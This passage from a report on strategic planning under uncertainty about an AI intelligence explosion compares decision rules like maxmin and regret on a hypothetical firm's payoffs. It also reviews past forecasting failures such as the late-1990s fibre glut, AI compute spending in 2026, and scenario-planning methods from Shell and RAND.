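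One rule is to choose the plan with the best worst-case expected value. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) consider a person who has too little information to form a single probability, so keeps a set of them and judges each option by its lowest expected utility. For the firm, the lowest expected value is −$42 million for full commitment and −$1.5 million for staged commitment, both at 5%, and −$28 million for the ordinary plan, at 40%. This rule therefore favours staged commitment.

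Another is to limit regret. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) defines the regret of keeping a plan as the most a person could expect to gain by switching, at any probability in the range. For the firm, each plan's regret is its largest figure in the table of losses, which is 56 for full commitment, 26 for staged commitment and 112 for the ordinary plan. Staged commitment is again the best choice because its regret is lowest.

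The result changes if the firm ignores the range and calculates regret from the two outcomes alone. If an explosion happens, staged commitment yields $140 million less than the best plan, and the ordinary plan yields $400 million less. If it doesn't happen, full commitment yields $80 million less than the best plan. The largest regret is now $80 million for full commitment, $140 million for staged commitment and $400 million for the ordinary plan, so this rule favours full commitment.

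*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) describes an intermediate version. It measures regret against somebody who knows the outcome, but averages that regret using each probability in the range. The table compares all four rules.

| Rule | Full | Staged | Ordinary | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst expected value, 5% to 40% | −42 | −1.5 | −28 | Staged |
| Largest expected regret against the best plan at the same probability | 56 | 26 | 112 | Staged |
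| Largest expected regret against someone who knows the outcome | 76 | 74 | 160 | Staged, narrowly |
| Largest regret across the two outcomes alone | 80 | 140 | 400 | Full |

The result in the third row is narrow and would reverse if the top of the range were 42% instead of 40%, so a firm using this version should not treat its answer as settled.

### Why the rules disagree

The rule that uses only the two outcomes gives the same answer whether the probability is 40% or 0.1%. Savage, who developed the regret-based form of the rule, illustrated this weakness with a hypothetical even-money bet, offered in the early 1950s, that internal combustion engines would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. The rule recommends tossing a coin to decide whether to accept, although betting against obsolescence was plainly sound. A firm should use this version only if it has no idea of the probability, so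 a firm that can defend a range of 5% to 40% should not use it.

Looking only at the worst *payoff* has the same fault. In Savage's example, a person wonders whether a ladder is defective. A new ladder costs a little, but using a defective one could cause a serious injury. Someone who looks only at the worst payoff will throw the ladder away even after many tests have found it sound. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule avoids this because evidence can narrow the range of probabilities. If the firm learned that the probability was between 5% and 8%, the ordinary plan would have the best worst-case expected value, at about +$10 million.

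Their rule can compare plans at different probabilities, whereas expected regret always compares them at the same one. The −$1.5 million for staged commitment assumes a probability of 5%, while the −$28 million for the ordinary plan assumes 40%, and the probability cannot be both. The rules also respond differently to a wider range. If the top of the range rose from 40% to 60%, the worst expected value of staged commitment would still be −$1.5 million, so their rule would still favour it. But its largest regret would rise to 64, above the 56 for full commitment, so the regret rule would switch to full commitment.

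The worst-case rule protects the firm from bad results, and the regret rule also protects it from missing very good ones. If the firm could divide its resources between plans and earn a proportionate share of each payoff, the worst-case rule would put 58.6% into the ordinary plan and 41.4% into staged commitment, which yields about $7.6 million whether or not an explosion happens. The rule based on expected regret at the same probability would put about 16% into full commitment and the rest into staged commitment, which lowers the largest expected regret from 26 to 22.

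The firm would accept these mixtures if it believed the probability was exactly 10.3% or exactly 26.3%, the two break-even values. Lim and Park show that rules of this kind can always be matched to such a "least favourable" probability, which depends on the payoffs and the available plans and need not represent what anyone believes. A firm that uses either rule is therefore in effect still using a probability, determined by the payoff table.

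Hedging is a large part of the case for Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. They show that the rule follows from a short list of conditions on a person's preferences. One of these, which they call uncertainty aversion, is that someone who is indifferent between two options should like a mixture of them at least as much as either. The guaranteed $7.6 million shows why a cautious firm might accept that condition. The rule suits an organisation that has to justify any loss to other people, such as a pension fund.

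A firm can also make the rule less cautious by using the Hurwicz criterion, which *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) describes among the classical rules. It takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases, and the firm chooses the weight on the worst case according to how pessimistic it wants to be. With this firm's expected values, staged commitment beats full commitment if the worst case gets more than 39% of the weight. A board may find it easier to agree that the weight should be above 39% than to agree on a probability.

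Committees can also use the regret rule. For a group whose members value outcomes alike but disagree about probabilities, Savage suggested choosing the plan that minimises the largest loss any member thinks the group is accepting. If one director puts the probability at 5% and another at 40%, neither thinks staged commitment sacrifices more than $26 million, but one thinks full commitment sacrifices $56 million. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes a similar use in climate policy, where he and two colleagues treated each credible climate model as possibly correct instead of averaging the models into a single forecast. That approach fits the dispute over whether experiments are a bottleneck, where the rival theories imply very different probabilities.

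Savage recognised that his committee rule was undemocratic, since one person with an extreme view has as much influence as twenty. It also rewards exaggeration, because the director who believes the probability is 40% could claim 60%, and the rule would then recommend full commitment. A firm can reduce this problem by excluding forecasters with bad records before it sets the range, and by collecting the estimates before anyone sees the payoff table.

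A further objection is that adding an option the firm rejects can change which of the others it chooses. Suppose a consultant proposes a reckless plan that would yield +600 with an explosion and −200 without one. Its largest expected regret is 174, so the firm rejects it. But the plan would be the best option if the probability of an explosion were 40%, which raises the regret of staged commitment at that probability from 26 to 62. The largest regret of full commitment stays at 56, so the firm switches from staged to full commitment. Savage compared this to a customer who hears that the butcher also has geese and says he will therefore have duck instead of chicken. He did not think this ruled out using the method as a rule of thumb, but by the 1972 edition of his book he had lost faith in minimax rules and listed them among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

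Lim and Park point out that a firm that uses one of these rules to decide in advance how it will respond to new evidence may prefer a different response once it sees the evidence. In their example, a drug regulator publishes its conditions for approval and then rejects a drug that meets all of them. A firm that updates a single probability and maximises expected value doesn't face this problem.

No rule is therefore clearly correct. Manski argues that when no plan is best in every case, a planner can call a choice reasonable but not optimal. For a firm with a defensible range, expected regret at the same probability seems the best default, because it uses the evidence and counts missed gains as well as losses. The firm should still calculate the worst expected values. If both rules favour the same plan, as they do here, the firm has little reason to argue about which to use. If the rules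 favour different plans, its directors should discuss whether they are more worried about losing money or missing an opportunity.

### Where the calculation misleads

These calculations assume that a dollar is worth the same to the firm in every outcome, but an explosion could change its value, as it could for traders in a prediction market. If a dollar is worth half as much to the firm after an explosion, the break-even probabilities rise from 10% and 26% to 19% and 42%. If it is worth twice as much, they fall to about 5% and 15%. A firm with an estimate of 20% would choose staged commitment in the first case and full commitment in the second, so it should discuss what it would use the money for before relying on the table.

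Savage notes that people can treat money as a measure of value only over a fairly narrow range of gains and losses. Suppose the firm has $50 million in reserves and cannot borrow. If the probability of an explosion is 30%, full commitment has a higher expected value than staged commitment ($48 million against $41 million), but it has a 70% chance of bankrupting the firm. The ordinary plan would bankrupt it if an explosion happened, so only staged commitment lets the firm survive whether or not one happens.

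A gamble with a good average payoff suits someone who can take it many times, but the firm makes this choice once. Owning many such firms would not reduce shareholders' risk much, because the same explosion would happen to all the firms or to none.

A better-funded firm can adjust for this risk by measuring proportional changes in its capital instead of dollar changes, so that every doubling is worth the same. If it starts with $150 million, the break-even probability between the ordinary plan and staged commitment stays at about 10%, but the break-even probability between staged and full commitment rises from 26% to 54%. An estimate of 40% would then favour staged commitment instead of full commitment.

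Suppose someone argues that full commitment has a small chance of making the firm the owner of a technology worth $1 trillion. If the firm estimates the probability of an intelligence explosion at 20%, the expected value of full commitment is only $12 million below that of staged commitment. A chance of about 1 in 83,000 of gaining $1 trillion would close that gap. Nobody can tell whether the true chance is that high or only 1 in 10 million, so the firm's whole strategy would depend on a number with no evidence behind it.

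One response is to ignore every probability below some threshold, such as 1 in 10,000. Savage was sceptical of theories that neglect improbable events, and thought such cut-offs tend to be ill defined. What a threshold excludes also depends on how the firm describes the future. The firm could split an outcome with a 1% chance into 200 more detailed versions, each with a chance of 1 in 20,000, and then ignore them all.

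It is more reasonable to ask how useful the money would be to the firm. If the firm with $150 million counts proportional changes in capital, full commitment is the better plan only if the trillion-dollar outcome has a probability of more than 3%. A large enough payoff could still dominate the result, so the firm should also calculate the expected values without the extreme outcome. If the choice changes, the directors should know they are betting on that outcome. None of this is a reason to dismiss a probability of 5%, which is far from tiny.

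Some intelligence explosions might destroy the firm or make it irrelevant, whatever it had done. These outcomes lower the expected value of every plan by the same amount, so they should not affect the choice. In one of Savage's examples, a person guesses the denomination of a coin and also pays a tax or receives a bonus that depends on the coin but not on the guess. The tax or bonus changes the person's income but not which guess is best.

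Leaving these outcomes in the estimate can lead the firm to the wrong plan. Suppose it puts the probability of an explosion at 30%, which is above the upper break-even probability and so favours full commitment. It then realises that 10 of those 30 percentage points come from explosions in which none of its plans would make a difference. Among the remaining possibilities, the probability of an explosion is 20/(20 + 70), or 22%, so staged commitment is better.

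If the firm would lose $200 million in such an explosion under all three plans, the plans have the same worst payoff, and a rule that compares only worst payoffs cannot choose between them. That outcome does not affect the regret rules, because every plan has zero regret in it.

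## What wrong estimates do to an organisation's strategy

It is too early to know what happens to organisations that misjudge the probability of an intelligence explosion, because most of the forecasts are for dates still in the future. But companies have often bet on how fast a technology would grow, and there is good evidence about some of the bets that failed.

### The internet-traffic claim and the fibre boom

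In the late 1990s, US telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than they could use. Many people in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. In *Internet growth* (2001), the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that it was doubling about once a year, and that nobody had produced hard data for the faster rate. Doubling every 100 days multiplies traffic by about 12.5 in a year, so the claim overstated traffic by a factor of about six after one year and about 1,600 after four.

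Internet traffic grew about a hundredfold during 1995 and 1996, then went back to doubling yearly, but people kept repeating the faster rate. In late 2000 James Crowe, head of the network company Level 3 Communications, cited it to financial analysts as proof that the supply of fibre in the United States could not meet demand within the next few years.

Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (2002) gives the make-up of US long-distance networks at the end of 1997. The last column below projects each part four years ahead at its actual growth rate, with the 1997 total set at 100.

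| Use | Share of bandwidth, 1997 | Yearly growth | Size after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Private business data lines | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Voice calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

Demand should therefore have grown about fourfold by the end of 2001, and it did. Over the same period, companies increased the total length of fibre fivefold, which would have been enough by itself to meet that demand. New equipment also let each fibre carry about 100 times as much data, so total capacity grew roughly 500-fold.

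If internet traffic really had doubled every 100 days, demand would have grown about 2,500-fold, and even this network would have been too small. A director who trusted the claim had no reason to think the company was overbuilding. Odlyzko points to a second mistake, applying the internet's supposed growth rate to the whole network when nine-tenths of it carried other traffic.

More than a dozen companies built expensive networks because of the claim, according to *Wildly optimistic data drove telecoms to build fiber glut*, Neowin's repost of an MSNBC story. The crash came in 2000, when investors realised that capacity greatly exceeded traffic (Coffman and Odlyzko, *Growth of the Internet*, 2001). This evidence doesn't show how much fibre the companies would have laid without the claim, because general enthusiasm for technology shares also made it easy to raise money.

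Anyone could have tested the claim at the time. The chairman of the London Internet Exchange said in March 2000 that its traffic doubled about every hundred days, but figures on the exchange's website implied a doubling time of 180 to 230 days, according to Odlyzko's *Internet growth myths*. UUNET, one of the largest network operators, said its capacity had to grow eightfold each year. Odlyzko calculated that, at that rate, the network UUNET had in 2000 would have consisted of only an eighth of a mile of high-speed line in 1994.

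Extrapolating a growth rate backwards and forwards takes a few minutes and can help check claims about AI too. For example, OpenAI reported a 100-fold rise in the share of its research computing power used to run coding models. That share can't rise 100-fold again unless it is still below 1%.

### Buying computing capacity in 2026

AI developers have to order computing capacity a year or two before they use it. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the risk of ordering too much. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion a year at the end of 2027. Anthropic could order computing capacity to match, at $1 trillion a year for five years. But if revenue then came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, "no hedge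 on earth" could prevent bankruptcy.

By itself, that example overstates the risk, because at tenfold yearly growth, revenue would rise from $800 billion to $1 trillion in about five weeks, and a lender might well cover the gap. Amodei's other examples are more convincing. If growth came a year late, revenue would total about $390 billion in the first year of payments, leaving Anthropic $610 billion short. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would reach only $250 billion by the end of 2027.

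A developer could forecast AI progress correctly and still go bankrupt by assuming that sales will follow on the same schedule. Amodei had a hunch that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" were one to three years away. He was much less sure how long trillions of dollars in revenue would then take to arrive, and thought it could be one year, two years or conceivably five.

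Anthropic therefore bought enough computing capacity to profit from strong growth, but not enough for another two years of tenfold growth. Patel objected that someone with Amodei's expectations should want far more, because the AI systems could do AI research even without customers, and a rival might buy the capacity instead. Amodei answered that the rival might go bankrupt first. He also had the impression that some other companies had not "written down the spreadsheet". Outsiders cannot check this, and he was talking about competitors.

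Executives at larger companies have argued the opposite. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting, partly because Alphabet could find other uses for spare capacity. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he thought the risk of investing too little was higher.

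Both views can be right, because the same error harms some companies more than others. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising and could survive a few years of idle data centres, but Anthropic probably could not. An organisation that copies a technology giant's willingness to overspend should first check that it has a comparable income.

Even the largest technology companies have less room for error than they did. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made over $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). In the first nine months of the year, these four companies and Oracle invested $556.9 billion and generated $542.9 billion in cash. *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that this was the first time since 2011 that the five companies' investment had exceeded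 their cash flow. A year earlier, they had a surplus of $143.5 billion. Bank of America expects the largest data-centre operators to invest up to $1,163 billion in 2027 and to fall about $163 billion short of covering it (LaC News24, *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, 2026).

The companies also have many ordinary customers to serve, so this spending is not a direct bet on an intelligence explosion. It is also not evidence that the demand will last. UUNET's claims in 1998 to 2000 were mostly about capacity, but people took them as evidence about traffic. The technology publisher O'Reilly suggests watching whether AI data centres stay heavily used for several years, and whether AI companies still depend on money from their own suppliers. If use falls while orders rise, a company is probably overcommitting. O'Reilly also notes that AI chips have a short useful life, so a buyer who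 orders too many cannot count on using them later.

### Organisations that prepared for too little

Undercommitment is harder to document than overcommitment because nobody records the sales a company loses by building too little, whereas building too much leaves idle equipment behind.

The telecommunications industry did both within a few years. The burst of traffic in 1995 and 1996 took network operators by surprise. Equipment makers did not yet have the technology to handle it, and local telephone companies were slow to supply lines. In a 2010 message to a network operators' mailing list, *Summary on Internet traffic growth myths*, Odlyzko reported that this shortage helped to slow traffic growth in 1997. Operators then added capacity very quickly, which made the 100-day claim look more credible. The industry, which had earlier planned for too little growth, now planned for growth like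 that of 1995 and 1996 to happen again.

In 2026 the largest buyers of computing capacity have mostly underestimated how much they would spend. The table gives Fitzgerald's figures for each company's planned 2026 capital investment, in billions of dollars.

| Company | Plan in January | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
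| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |

According to The Slop News, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told analysts that the company had "continued to underestimate our compute needs", and Meta's shares fell about 7% after it raised its spending plan. The repeated underestimates matter more than the size of the revision, because repeated errors in the same direction are an early sign of undercommitment. However, an executive asking investors to accept higher spending has a reason to call it a need.

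Anthropic also met more demand than it had planned for. Its revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, a pace that would multiply it about 80-fold over a full year. But if revenue had grown only another 3.3-fold over the remaining nine months, growth for the whole year would have matched the tenfold increase that Amodei had described in February. An organisation can therefore forecast a year's growth correctly and still be unprepared for demand in the first few months.

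Such a shortage can look like success in the accounts. Amodei told Patel that a developer that underestimates demand makes a higher profit, because paying customers use chips that it had meant for research. Later, though, its next model is worse than it could have been. Directors who watch only profit would miss this, so they should also ask how long research teams wait for chips and how often the company has to limit customers' use.

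The evidence on security is less direct, because it doesn't prove that anyone had planned for slow AI progress. Anthropic's Mythos model found 271 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and thousands more in private companies' software. A company that had hired only enough staff to repair flaws at the rate people find them would soon fall behind. A growing list of unrepaired flaws would be an early sign of this.

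Chegg, a US company that sells homework help, is a clearer case of a product that AI made obsolete. In May 2023 it told investors that ChatGPT had had no noticeable effect on new sign-ups until that March. It had already announced an AI product, but its business kept shrinking, and in October 2025 it cut about 45% of its staff, blaming AI and lower traffic from Google. The first warning was a change in new sign-ups, before most existing customers had left. Chegg responded within weeks, so a better forecast might have helped it cut costs or sell the business earlier, but not save the product.

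### How bad estimates take hold

A guess can gain authority just by being repeated. In *Historical query concerning the Internet bubble* (2010), Odlyzko traced the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days to a white paper by the software company Inktomi, which attributed it to UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell. Margherio, Henry and colleagues (1998) then used it in *The Emerging Digital Economy*, a report for the US Department of Commerce. They stated it as a fact on page 2, and only on page 8 called it UUNET's estimate and cited Inktomi. The news agency AP reported the claim as something "the government said", although it came from UUNET, which sold network capacity and gained if people believed it.

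The Forecasting Research Institute's 23% also changed meaning, from a predicted share of votes to a "chance" of rapid AI progress. A figure quoted without its source or qualifications is a warning sign. Before a board relies on an estimate, somebody should trace it to the person who measured or guessed it.

People may also keep a number because it supports something they already want. At the end of 2000, the managers of AT&T's internet service were telling customers that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. AT&T's own researchers, including Odlyzko, had published an estimate of twofold, but the managers had not heard of it. Odlyzko persuaded them that the lower estimate was right, and was surprised that many seemed disappointed, since AT&T's traffic was growing about fourfold a year and the correction meant the company was gaining market share. But the belief that it was falling behind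 had helped them get money from head office.

Engineers at other companies also knew the claim was false. Some kept quiet out of loyalty to colleagues, and Odlyzko found that the claim was "handy in internal fights over power and resources". Odlyzko collected these recollections a decade later, so they show that the motive existed but not how common it was. A director can test for this motive by asking which estimate would have led the team to cancel the project. If nobody can name one, the estimate probably had little to do with the decision.

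People can remember a single date and forget the range it came from. The year in the title of *AI 2027*, for example, was earlier than its authors' median forecasts. Mowshowitz worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than as one possibility, and thinks a plan is bad if it fails whenever events come later than expected. It is conjecture that organisations make this mistake in their budgets, but it would be easy to spot. If a forecast gives a 50% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2027, and an organisation plans to spend all its reserves by then, it will have nothing left in the half of cases where superintelligence hasn't arrived.

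Organisations may also rebuild their plans each time a prominent forecast changes, though this is conjecture. A firm that restarted a year-long retraining programme each time the AI Futures Project revised its forecast in 2026 would not have finished one by December. Some revisions also mean less than they seem to. In July, Microsoft lowered its investment plan for 2026 from about $190 billion to $175 billion because it changed how it accounted for buildings and leases. A supplier that took this as a fall in demand would have cut production for no reason. Managers can check whether they are changing plans too often by counting the projects they cancel before those projects produce anything.

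The most damaging mistake is to take a hard-to-reverse step based on evidence that could soon change. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because an AI voice system had reduced the number of calls. The staff union said calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime to cope. In August the bank apologised and reversed the decision. It could do this easily because the cuts were small and recent, but a firm that had dismissed thousands of people a year earlier could not have got most of them back. The bank's own call records and overtime bills would have been an early sign that the cuts were a mistake.

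Long contracts carry the same risk even when the forecast is right. In 2001, companies still sold capacity on undersea cables in 25-year contracts. Odlyzko calculated that if traffic doubled yearly, a buyer would need almost ten times as much capacity after three years, and the original line would barely be worth keeping. He advised buyers to spread the cost over about three years instead of 25. An organisation can compare how long a commitment lasts with how often its estimate has changed enough to alter the plan. A ten-year lease is a cause for concern if the estimate behind it has changed that much twice in the past year.

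### Bad estimates and bad luck

A good estimate can still be followed by a bad result. The hypothetical firm that put the probability of an explosion at 20% chose staged commitment, knowing it would probably earn less than under the ordinary plan. If no explosion happens, its directors have no reason to punish whoever made the estimate. They should judge the estimate by what the firm knew when it decided and what it could easily have found out. By that standard, the 100-day claim was a bad estimate, because public figures already contradicted it.

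Some plans fall short for reasons unrelated to the forecast. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its investment plan by another $5 billion in October 2026 because other companies were late in delivering capacity. That cut doesn't show whether Microsoft had judged demand correctly.

An organisation with a sound forecast can still be hurt if it misjudges how others will act on a worse one. When the cable company Global Crossing planned its transatlantic cable, it assumed that demand would roughly double each year, which was about right, while much of the industry was talking about tenfold growth. It also assumed that competitors would struggle to get undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits. Competitors who believed in the faster growth got them anyway and built rival cables. Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, partly because of these cables and partly because it had expanded heavily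 on land. An organisation that thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely therefore still has to consider what its competitors, suppliers and lenders will do if they expect one.

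## Planning with scenarios when no probability can be trusted

An organisation that distrusts every available probability can still write scenarios, which are descriptions of different possible futures, and work out how its plans would fare in each. Herman Kahn and colleagues developed the technique at RAND in the 1950s to show the US Air Force how different sequences of events could lead to nuclear war, and large companies adopted it in the 1970s.

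### How Shell used scenarios

The best-known example comes from the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, where the economist Pierre Wack led the scenario work before the 1973 oil crisis. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) describes a failed early attempt in France. The planners combined two obvious unknowns, the supply of natural gas and whether France would open up its oil market, into four scenarios. These led to simplistic strategies that contradicted each other. Wack concluded that it doesn't help managers to see several values for something they already know is uncertain.

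The team then looked for the driving forces, meaning the interests and limits of the people whose decisions would determine the oil price. It compared each exporting country's oil reserves with its government's ability to spend the income. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but could not usefully spend much more money, while Indonesia needed money but had too little oil. Wack found no exporter with both ample reserves and ample use for the income, so exporters would have good reason to hold back production just as importers wanted much more oil. He called such a result a predetermined element because its causes were already in place, as when heavy rain in the upper Ganges basin means a flood downstream a few days later.

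In September 1972 the team showed Shell's top managers two families of scenarios. In the first, the oil supply was disrupted, and governments and companies responded in different ways. In the second, supply stayed sufficient, and the team used these scenarios to show how much good luck that would take. One of them needed three "miracles": large discoveries in every oil region at once, exporters willing to pump whatever importers wanted, and no war or accident that required spare capacity.

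Shell asked its main operating companies to test their existing strategies against two of the disruption scenarios and a milder one. In 1973 the team added "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. The disruption came that October, about two years before the date in the 1972 scenarios.

Good scenarios did not guarantee action at Shell. Wack admits that no more than a third of the company's important decision centres were acting on the 1972 scenarios in the months after they saw them. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, Shell's first scenarios were poorly received because a small group of central planners wrote them without involving enough senior leaders.

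A planner thinking about an intelligence explosion can separate the predetermined from the uncertain in the same way. Most of the chips that AI companies have already paid for will arrive whatever anyone forecasts, so every scenario should include them. It is uncertain whether a shortage of chips for experiments would stop an explosion, so the scenarios should differ on that point.

### Whether scenario planning improves decisions

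Companies have used scenarios for half a century with little proof that they work. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier experiments on how scenarios affect managers' judgement, and all three tested students. One field study linked scenario planning to higher profits, but stronger firms may be more likely to use it.

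Phadnis and colleagues ran workshops at three US transport organisations, where experts judged real investments before and after working with scenarios. In one workshop, 27 experts chose between four ways of investing in each type of infrastructure, ranging from specific projects to a general allocation of funds. After the scenario work, the share of choices going to the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%, and the share going to a much more flexible one rose from 12% to 23%.

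This is useful evidence that scenarios make people value flexibility, but it doesn't show that the new choices were better. The workshops had no control groups, and the experts did not have to live with the consequences of their choices. The scenarios also did not reduce overconfidence. In the workshop that measured confidence most finely, average confidence was 81% both before and after.

Later laboratory work is consistent with this. Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, found that analysing several scenarios helped people abandon a strategy that had stopped working, in a game where they had to change strategy to succeed. Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, showed in a controlled experiment that an adapted method can make people consider surprising extremes. Both results matter for an intelligence explosion,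 which would be an extreme event that makes old strategies fail. But neither experiment followed a real organisation, and Frith and Tapinos (2020) complain that the literature rarely shows how any particular step in scenario planning leads to a particular result.

Many organisations also do scenario planning badly. In a 2013 survey reported in McKinsey's *Overcoming obstacles to effective scenario planning*, 40% of respondents said it had little effectiveness. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of 24 large Australian companies that had to report on climate scenarios. Many treated the work as "box-ticking", and only some could point to a changed investment or business model.

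Chermack and colleagues also describe a case at NASA's Johnson Space Center. In 2006 its leaders rejected scenarios that included commercial human spaceflight, which many of them thought unrealistic, and wrote their own based on the centre's traditional role. The rejected ideas later influenced the centre's partnerships. A board that finds an intelligence explosion absurd could likewise reject a scenario that includes one, so somebody outside the leadership should have the right to put a scenario on the list.

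### Attaching probabilities to scenarios

Wack refused to assign probabilities to scenarios, and a colleague recalled him calling probability analysis "an enemy to thinking". *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) gives the arguments for and against. Opponents fear that managers will plan for the most likely scenario and ignore the others, including the most dangerous one. They also find that teams can agree on what is plausible but rarely on how likely it is.

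General Electric attached probabilities to its scenarios in the early 1970s. Millett, who ran more than 100 scenario projects and mostly used probabilities, argues that without them managers typically favour whichever scenario suits the company's culture or hopes. Having to state a probability makes managers explain their assumptions, which colleagues can then challenge.

Another difficulty is that a detailed scenario has almost no chance of matching events exactly. Probabilities make sense only for broad groups of futures, such as "an explosion that reaches our customers before 2030", and the groups must not overlap or leave anything out. Ramírez and Selin (2014) recommend combining plausibility and probability in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*. One sensible combination, much like robust decision making, is to write the scenarios and test plans without probabilities,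 then add probabilities at the end if the choice depends on them.

### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for problems where experts can't agree on a model or its probabilities. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as improving decisions rather than predictions. The method starts with a plan and looks for futures in which it fails, whereas an ordinary analysis starts with a forecast and looks for the best plan.

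RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* presents the method as a cycle of four steps:

1. List the goals, the possible strategies and the uncertainties.
2. Use a computer model to run each strategy through many futures, often thousands.
3. Search the results for the conditions that separate success from failure.
4. Compare what each strategy gains and gives up, then choose one or amend it and repeat the cycle.

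In an early application, RAND researchers asked whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for clean technology. They simulated 1,611 futures that fitted the historical data but differed widely in greenhouse gas emissions by mid-century. The tax alone did best in futures where new technology spread easily and climate change did little damage, and the combination did best in the rest. The researchers then had a computer search for plausible futures that contradicted this result, and it found none.

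The model in such an analysis only has to show what follows from each set of assumptions. The growth models of AI research are better suited to this than to predicting the date of an intelligence explosion.

### Four futures for one firm

A hypothetical accounting-software firm has $60 million in cash and can't borrow. It is considering three plans for the three years from January 2027, and wants one that never leaves it without cash.

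- *Commit now.* The firm rebuilds its products for far more capable AI. It loses $2 million a month until an explosion reaches its customers, and then makes a profit.
- *Wait.* The firm keeps its present products and breaks even. If an explosion comes, rebuilding takes 12 months.
- *Stage.* A small team prepares replacement products for $0.5 million a month, which cuts the rebuilding time to six months. The firm also signs a three-year computing contract for $1.2 million a month. Customers' fees cover the contract unless a government pauses AI development, in which case the firm can't sell the new services.

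While it rebuilds, the firm loses $4 million a month in a slow explosion and $10 million a month in a fast one, because customers leave faster. The table shows the firm's lowest cash balance, in millions of dollars, if an explosion arrives in month 12 or a pause lasts all three years.

| Plan | No explosion | Slow explosion | Fast explosion | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit now | Runs out | 36 | 36 | Runs out |
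| Wait | 60 | 12 | Runs out | 60 |
| Stage | 42 | 30 | Runs out | Runs out |
| Stage, amended | 31 | 34 | 10 | 28 |

The four futures show that every original plan can fail, but not the exact conditions under which each one does. The firm therefore varies the month of the explosion from 1 to 24 and the monthly loss from $2 million to $12 million, in steps of $1 million, which gives 264 futures. Waiting fails in the 168 where the loss exceeds $5 million a month. The staged plan fails in 84, nearly all with losses of at least $10 million a month. Committing now fails in none of the 264, but it does fail if no explosion has arrived by month 30.

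The staged plan fails in a fast explosion because rebuilding takes six months, which is too long. For another $0.2 million a month, the firm could test the replacement products with real customers and cut the rebuilding time to four months. The number of failures would fall from 84 to nine.

The plan would still fail in a pause because of the computing contract. Suppose the supplier will let the firm cancel at three months' notice in return for $0.1 million a month. With this clause the firm survives a pause, but it has slightly less cash when an explosion arrives, so the number of failures rises from nine to 13. All 13 combine a late explosion with losses of at least $11 million a month. The directors can now choose between protection against a pause and protection against a late, very fast explosion.

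### Using published scenarios

Few organisations can write good AI scenarios from scratch, but several groups have published scenarios they can use. *AI 2027* gives a dated sequence of events and two endings, one in which AI companies race ahead and one in which they slow down. A firm can work out how each event would affect its customers, suppliers and staff. It should then repeat the exercise with every date two years later, because the scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 came true more slowly than forecast.

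Official scenarios are usually less detailed but cover a wider range of outcomes. In 2023 the UK Government Office for Science published five for 2030, including one in which AI disappoints. The OECD's scenarios, also for 2030, range from stalled to accelerating progress. A public body may find official scenarios easier to use than one by campaigners, because it won't seem to be endorsing anyone's forecast. O'Reilly offers a simpler pair for businesses, in which AI either transforms the economy within a decade or spreads slowly, like earlier technologies. It expects the outcome to fall somewhere between the two.

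The main danger is that a detailed story seems more likely than it is. Each added detail makes a story less probable but can make it easier to imagine. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that there would be both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations. The second group gave a probability more than three times as high, although the two events together could not be more likely than the break in relations alone.

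Phadnis and colleagues found that studying a single scenario can sway experts' judgement of an investment. Each expert studied one scenario before the groups compared notes. In one workshop, when experts changed their minds about an investment that looked useful in their own scenario, 63% of the changes were in its favour. When the investment looked wasteful, 69% of the changes were against it. The experts had learned nothing about which scenario would happen, so a board that reads only *AI 2027* will probably become too favourable to plans that suit that scenario. It should read at least one contrasting scenario before discussing any plan.

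### Whether AI has too many unknowns

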